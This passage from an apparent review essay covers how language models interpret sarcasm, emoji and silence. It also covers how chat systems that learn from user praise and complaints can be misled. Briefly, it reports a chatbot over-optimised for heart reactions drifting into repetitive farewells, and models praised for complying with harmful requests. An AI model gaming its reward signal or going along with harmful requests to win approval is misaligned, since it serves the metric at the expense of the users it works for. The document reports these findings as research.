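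Models matched people's average ratings better than their judgments of which sentences were similar. Given the same instructions as the students, GPT-4 came closest on similarity, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.85 depending on the type of sentence. The correlation between two groups of students was 0.95 or higher. Llama 3.2 3B showed no agreement with people on sarcastic sentences, with a correlation of 0.007. Size made little difference among three Gemma models, including the recent Gemma 4 31B. The sarcastic sentences were short remarks without context, such as "I love your shirt, for now", so some of the disagreement between models and people may come from different assumptions about the context.

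### When the words are missing

Users sometimes react without words, and models interpret these reactions less accurately than verbal ones. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tests models on dialogues in which the reply is silence, an emoji or a described gesture. In one, a person refuses a request for help with moving house by staying silent. The table compares the models' accuracy on replies with and without words.

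| | Replies in words | Replies without words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The models' average accuracy was 0.67 for gestures, 0.51 for emoji and 0.45 for silence. Many wrong answers were literal or vague, such as saying that one person asked a question and the other did not respond. These answers were true but uninformative, so some models may have been able to interpret a reply but tended not to. Giving the models a few worked examples improved their performance. Even so, a learner that relied on these models could miss the meaning of a rolling-eyes emoji sent in reply to a proposed flight.

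### Reading one person's remarks

Models' scores on short-story tests seem to measure more than vocabulary. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) tested 48 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on nonliteral and indirect language also tended to do well on questions about what characters believe, want or feel (correlation 0.68). Accuracy on those questions was a better predictor of how well a model handled nonliteral language than general language tests were, even after accounting for model size.

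However, the stories make it easy to guess what the speaker likes. Readers recognise the father's irony because hardly anyone enjoys listening to children fight, and none of the stories is about a father who does. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their "correct" answers reflect a norm and don't capture how individuals differ in their use of nonliteral language. PragMega+ does pair ironic remarks with sincere ones, but in the example about the tidy bedroom, the state of the room changes while the father's taste for tidiness stays the same.

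Some sarcasm detectors build in the assumption that the speaker has ordinary tastes. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, describe a remark u as sarcastic if

sign(M(u)) ≠ sign(E(C(u)))

Here M(u) is how positive or negative the words are, C(u) is the situation in which someone might say them, and E is how people would normally feel about that situation. A language model estimates all three from the remark alone. The system also estimates the speaker's intention, then combines these clues into a probability of sarcasm.

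"I love five o'clock flights" is worded positively, but most people would feel negative about the situation, so the rule counts the remark as sarcastic whoever says it. Inoshita and Mizuno report that their system outperformed other methods on standard benchmarks. It could still misread people with unusual tastes, because a system that assumes everyone has ordinary tastes can score well on a benchmark where most speakers do.

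High scores on written stories are therefore good evidence that a model knows what most people would mean by a remark in a given situation, but weak evidence that it can interpret a particular person's remarks. A better test would keep the remark and the situation the same and change what the model knows about the speaker. Suppose two users are offered a 5 a.m. flight and both say "Five in the morning. Lovely." One has often chosen such flights when later ones cost the same, and the other has always asked to leave after nine. A model that used this information should interpret the first user's remark as sincere and the second user's as sarcastic. For a user with no history, it should give a probability for each meaning instead of choosing one, but a multiple-choice test scored only on accuracy gives no credit for that.

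## Learning from what users say in conversation

A chat system can keep learning after release from how users react to it. Nobody has to label its replies, because people praise and complain in the course of ordinary use. But the system has to infer from their words which replies were good, so a sarcastic user can teach it the opposite of what she wants.

### Sentiment as a reward

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built an early system of this kind. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, and used the users' reactions as rewards for training new chatbots. The reward was a weighted sum of seven measures, including the sentiment of the user's messages (about 14% of the weight), the number of words the user typed, and how often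 "ha" appeared. To measure sentiment, the researchers used DeepMoji, a neural network that predicts which of 64 common emoji would go with a text, and gave each emoji a positive or negative value.

The chatbots learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value Q of each possible next word a at a point s in the conversation. In its basic form, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

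where r is the reward, s′ is the conversation as it stands afterwards, and γ, here 0.5, discounts future rewards. Suppose the chatbot gives a useless answer and the user types "brilliant, thanks". If DeepMoji scores this as positive, r goes up and the chatbot becomes more likely to give such answers. The remark also becomes part of s′, so it can raise the estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go. Adding "haha" would earn the chatbot a reward for laughter, and a long sarcastic rant would earn one for length.

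Jaques and colleagues note that DeepMoji did well on irony and sarcasm benchmarks, so it might have detected some of these remarks. But it scored the user's message on its own, so "brilliant, thanks" would get the same score whether the answer before it was good or bad.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with 45,179 exchanges. A chatbot trained only to elicit positive sentiment received an average quality rating of 2.60 out of 7, compared with 2.65 for the chatbot they started from. None of the retrained chatbots beat the original. They suspect that the small dataset made the chatbots repetitive. They did not measure sarcasm, so it is unclear whether it played any part.

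### Praise and complaints in real chat logs

Real users complain to chatbots far more often than they praise them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. They found that complaints were common later in the conversations and praise was rare.

When praise is rare, a little sarcasm can badly distort a system's count of it. Suppose 1,000 messages contain 20 sincere compliments and 200 complaints, and 5% of the complaints are phrased as sarcastic compliments. A system that takes them literally will count 30 compliments, a third of which are really complaints.

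No published study appears to have measured how often praise for an assistant is sarcastic. Liu and colleagues used one category for praise, with "Great job!" as the example, and four for complaints, but none for sarcasm. Sarcasm would be only one source of error. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into praise, complaints and neither, it agreed with the researchers on only 55% of them. Even sincere praise could mislead a learner, because some users praised a model for going along with harmful requests.

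Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints and got mixed results when they used them to improve a model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) also set praise aside but found complaints more useful than Liu and colleagues had. A small model fixed the problem in 53% of cases when it could read a real user's complaint and in 26% when it could not. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the fixes, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on the real complaints.

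Ignoring praise also limits the harm from sarcasm. If the software mistakes a sarcastic "brilliant" for praise, it loses a complaint but does not reward the bad answer. Ignoring praise would hurt a preference learner more, because it would lose all the sincere praise as well. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also discarded about half of the complaints because those complaints would not apply to everyone who asked the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, which is the kind of remark a preference learner needs.

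Learning from reactions instead of words also avoids the problem of sarcastic wording. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, partly because hearts are easy to interpret. Users gave them to only about 0.1% of messages. The training raised that rate by up to 28% in live tests, but training too heavily for hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A heart also gives little information about what the user liked in a reply.

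Sarcastic praise would do less harm if software could reliably detect it, but Inoshita and Mizuno report that their system missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication", which came with a second sentence of equally warm praise. The system scored both the wording and the normal reaction to the situation at 0.80, so it found no mismatch. *ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for speech assistants, uses a language model to write messages that are ambiguous in this way. One of the examples for these messages is "Wow, you're really on top of things today!", which could be sincere or sarcastic depending on the speaker's tone or what the assistant has just done.

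### A model that learns every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a system misreads its users and keeps training on the results. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters shops for a simulated user in WebShop, a mock online store. Each day it attempts 30 shopping requests, and the user reacts to each one. A judge then decides which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the system trains a small set of added weights on the chosen attempts and on those chosen on recent nights, leaving the original model unchanged. The next morning, the model is tested on 50 requests that it never trains on and scored from 0 to 100. Kongsilp calls each run of this loop a life.

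When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp therefore built a separate model, the "feedback sense", to score the learner's attempts. Its input includes the user's request, what the user did next and what the user said, but never what the learner did. Its weights stay fixed, so the nightly training can't change how it scores. It outputs 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong), 0 (wrong) or null (unclear). Attempts that score 100 or 80 become lessons, and an 80 counts half as much as a 100. After a 20 or a 0, the learner gets one more try.

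The first version learned from about 45,500 reactions, mostly from chat logs with satisfaction labels. For the second, Kongsilp had a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, label about 111,000 reactions from public datasets. The larger model also wrote 4,728 reactions, some of them sarcastic, because such datasets contain few difficult cases. The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if so. Its labelling guide classes sarcasm as unclear, along with hedging, silence and thanks for the effort. The table shows how the first version interpreted some typical reactions and how the guides for the other two classify them.

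| Reaction | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | null | null |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | 100 | often approval | null |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Qwen3-32B mistook about half of its own sarcastic reactions for approval, even though the third version's guide told it to treat sarcasm as unclear. It made the same mistake with about half of the politely unhappy ones. Kongsilp concludes that using a larger model doesn't by itself solve the problem. But the result could also mean that the model is bad at writing sarcasm, and nobody appears to have checked whether people would recognise these reactions as sarcastic. The third version learned from the same labels, so it may make the same mistake, although it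 ignores answers in which it has low confidence.

Kongsilp measured the benefit of the extra question by giving the second and third versions the same 2,622 reactions from simulated shoppers. The second version counted 15.8% of the reactions in which the shopper gave up or complained politely as success, and the third only 1.0%. But the third version also missed more real approval. It counted 59% of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", as success, compared with 70% for the second.

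This is a good trade when most attempts fail. If nine users give up or complain politely for every one who plainly accepts a purchase, about two thirds of the second version's lessons from such users would be failures, compared with about 13% for the third.

### What a few bad lessons did

With the second version as judge, three of five lives collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had learned from one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user politely gave up. In one such attempt, a shopper who had asked for loafers thanked the model for trying and left, and the second version gave this a score of 100. The other two lives reached 55 and 57 by day 14. With the third version, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single attempt in which the user gave up.

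One bad lesson could do so much damage because the model had at most six lessons on its first night. The task was also unusually simple. The model learned little more than to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps, and the collapsed models had mostly stopped buying. Bad lessons might damage a more complicated skill more gradually.

Across 97 lives, the share of failed attempts among the lessons in the first 14 days had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final exam score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the lives whose judge knew the true outcomes. The first night provides cleaner evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a feedback sense in the shop, seven learned from a failed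 attempt that night. Six of those seven collapsed, and none of the other 13 did.

Keeping failures out of the lessons did not prevent a long-run decline. The four surviving lives with the third version fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only 10–13% of their successes, or about two lessons a day, while the judge with access to the outcomes provided about 20. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because lives with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment.

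A judge that never missed sarcasm could still be misled by sincere users. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. About 80% of the conversations that the third version accepted were failures in which the customers had sincerely thanked the model.

None of these collapses involved sarcasm, because the simulated shoppers could praise, complain or politely give up but were never sarcastic. The study also had only one author, no real users, no learner larger than 1.7 billion parameters and at most five lives for each condition. Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second fail, and the third version's labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell. Its better results with these shoppers are therefore not an independent test.

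Sarcastic praise would presumably do similar damage if the judge accepted it. Before training, the model fails about 24 of its 30 daily requests. If users responded to one failure in twelve with sarcastic praise, and the judge accepted half of it, as Qwen3-32B did, the first night would include one bad lesson on average.

### What to do with a doubtful remark

A learner can ignore a remark that may be sarcastic, give it less weight, or keep both readings open. To compare these options, take the earlier detector, which flags 80% of sarcastic remarks and 10% of sincere ones, and suppose again that 5% of remarks are sarcastic. If the true weight is −10 and the errors are spread evenly, the learner's estimate will settle at these values:

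| What the learner does with flagged remarks | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Reverses them | −7.9 |
| Takes them literally | −9.0 |
| Gives them half weight | −9.4 |
| Ignores them | −9.8 |
| Considers both readings, with the correct error rates | −10.0 |

Ignoring remarks flagged as sarcastic works well here, and it doesn't require knowing the detector's error rate. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* cites a study of texts about the nuclear industry in which removing sarcasm helped make sentiment analysis more robust. But false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. If someone sincerely loves early flights, a detector that relies on what most people like may flag nearly everything she says about them. A learner that ignores all those remarks will never learn this preference from what she says.

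Giving flagged remarks half weight preserves some of that information. Kongsilp gives half weight to answers of 80, though it does so because "fine, next" expresses less approval than praise does. Half weight helps only if the learner has other evidence to outweigh a misleading remark, which it may not have on the first night. It also moves the estimate toward the literal meaning even when the remark is more likely ironic than sincere.

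If the learner keeps both readings open, it can use later evidence to decide between them. In the earlier example, 2% of travellers like early flights, and hearing "I love it" raises the learner's probability that the speaker likes them to 16%. Suppose she then chooses a five o'clock flight over a nine o'clock one at the same price. Of travellers who like early flights, 80% would make that choice, compared with 5% of the others. The probability rises to 75%. If the learner had ignored her remark, it would be 25%.

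This approach requires a reasonable estimate of how often people are sarcastic. It also takes more computation. Ten doubtful remarks with two possible readings each can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a practical system would have to drop the unlikely combinations. The later evidence could come from users' actions. Kongsilp proposes learning from actions such as purchases, returns and cancellations. For example, a user may politely thank an assistant for the wrong shoes and then return them.

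### When to ask

The learner could also ask the user what she meant, but questions take time and can be annoying. Liu and colleagues note that asking for feedback can be disruptive. Jaques and colleagues added buttons for rating each reply and encouraged users to click them, but people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. Let d be the probability that the learner's best guess about the user's preference is wrong, and e the probability that her answer would mislead it. Let L be the loss from acting on the wrong preference, and c the cost of the question to her. Without asking, the learner expects to lose d × L. If it asks and follows the answer, it expects to lose e × L + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

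(d − e) × L > c

Suppose that booking the wrong flight is as bad for the user as losing 50 euros, being asked a question is as bad as losing 2 euros, and 5% of her answers are misleading. The learner should then ask whenever its best guess has more than a 9% chance of being wrong. About 30% of the remarks flagged by the detector above are sarcastic, compared with about 1% of the others, so the learner should ask only about flagged remarks.

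The learner should also ask the traveller who says "I love it" about an early flight when only 2% of people like them. If it always assumed sarcasm, the likelier reading, it would misread all 18 sincere enthusiasts among the 116 people who say this. If it asked everyone, it would misread only about six of the 116, probably including just one of the enthusiasts.

The answer changes if one mistake costs much less than the other. If the traveller loses only 10 euros by missing out on an early flight she would have liked, a 16% chance of that mistake costs her 1.60 euros on average, less than the cost of the question. But a preference usually affects more than one decision. Over 20 bookings the expected loss would be 32 euros, and a single question could prevent most of it.

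Asking a question is useless if the answer is no more reliable than the learner's guess, however much is at stake. Requests are likely to be more reliable than comments, so "Shall I look for a flight after nine instead?" would probably work better than "Were you being sarcastic?"
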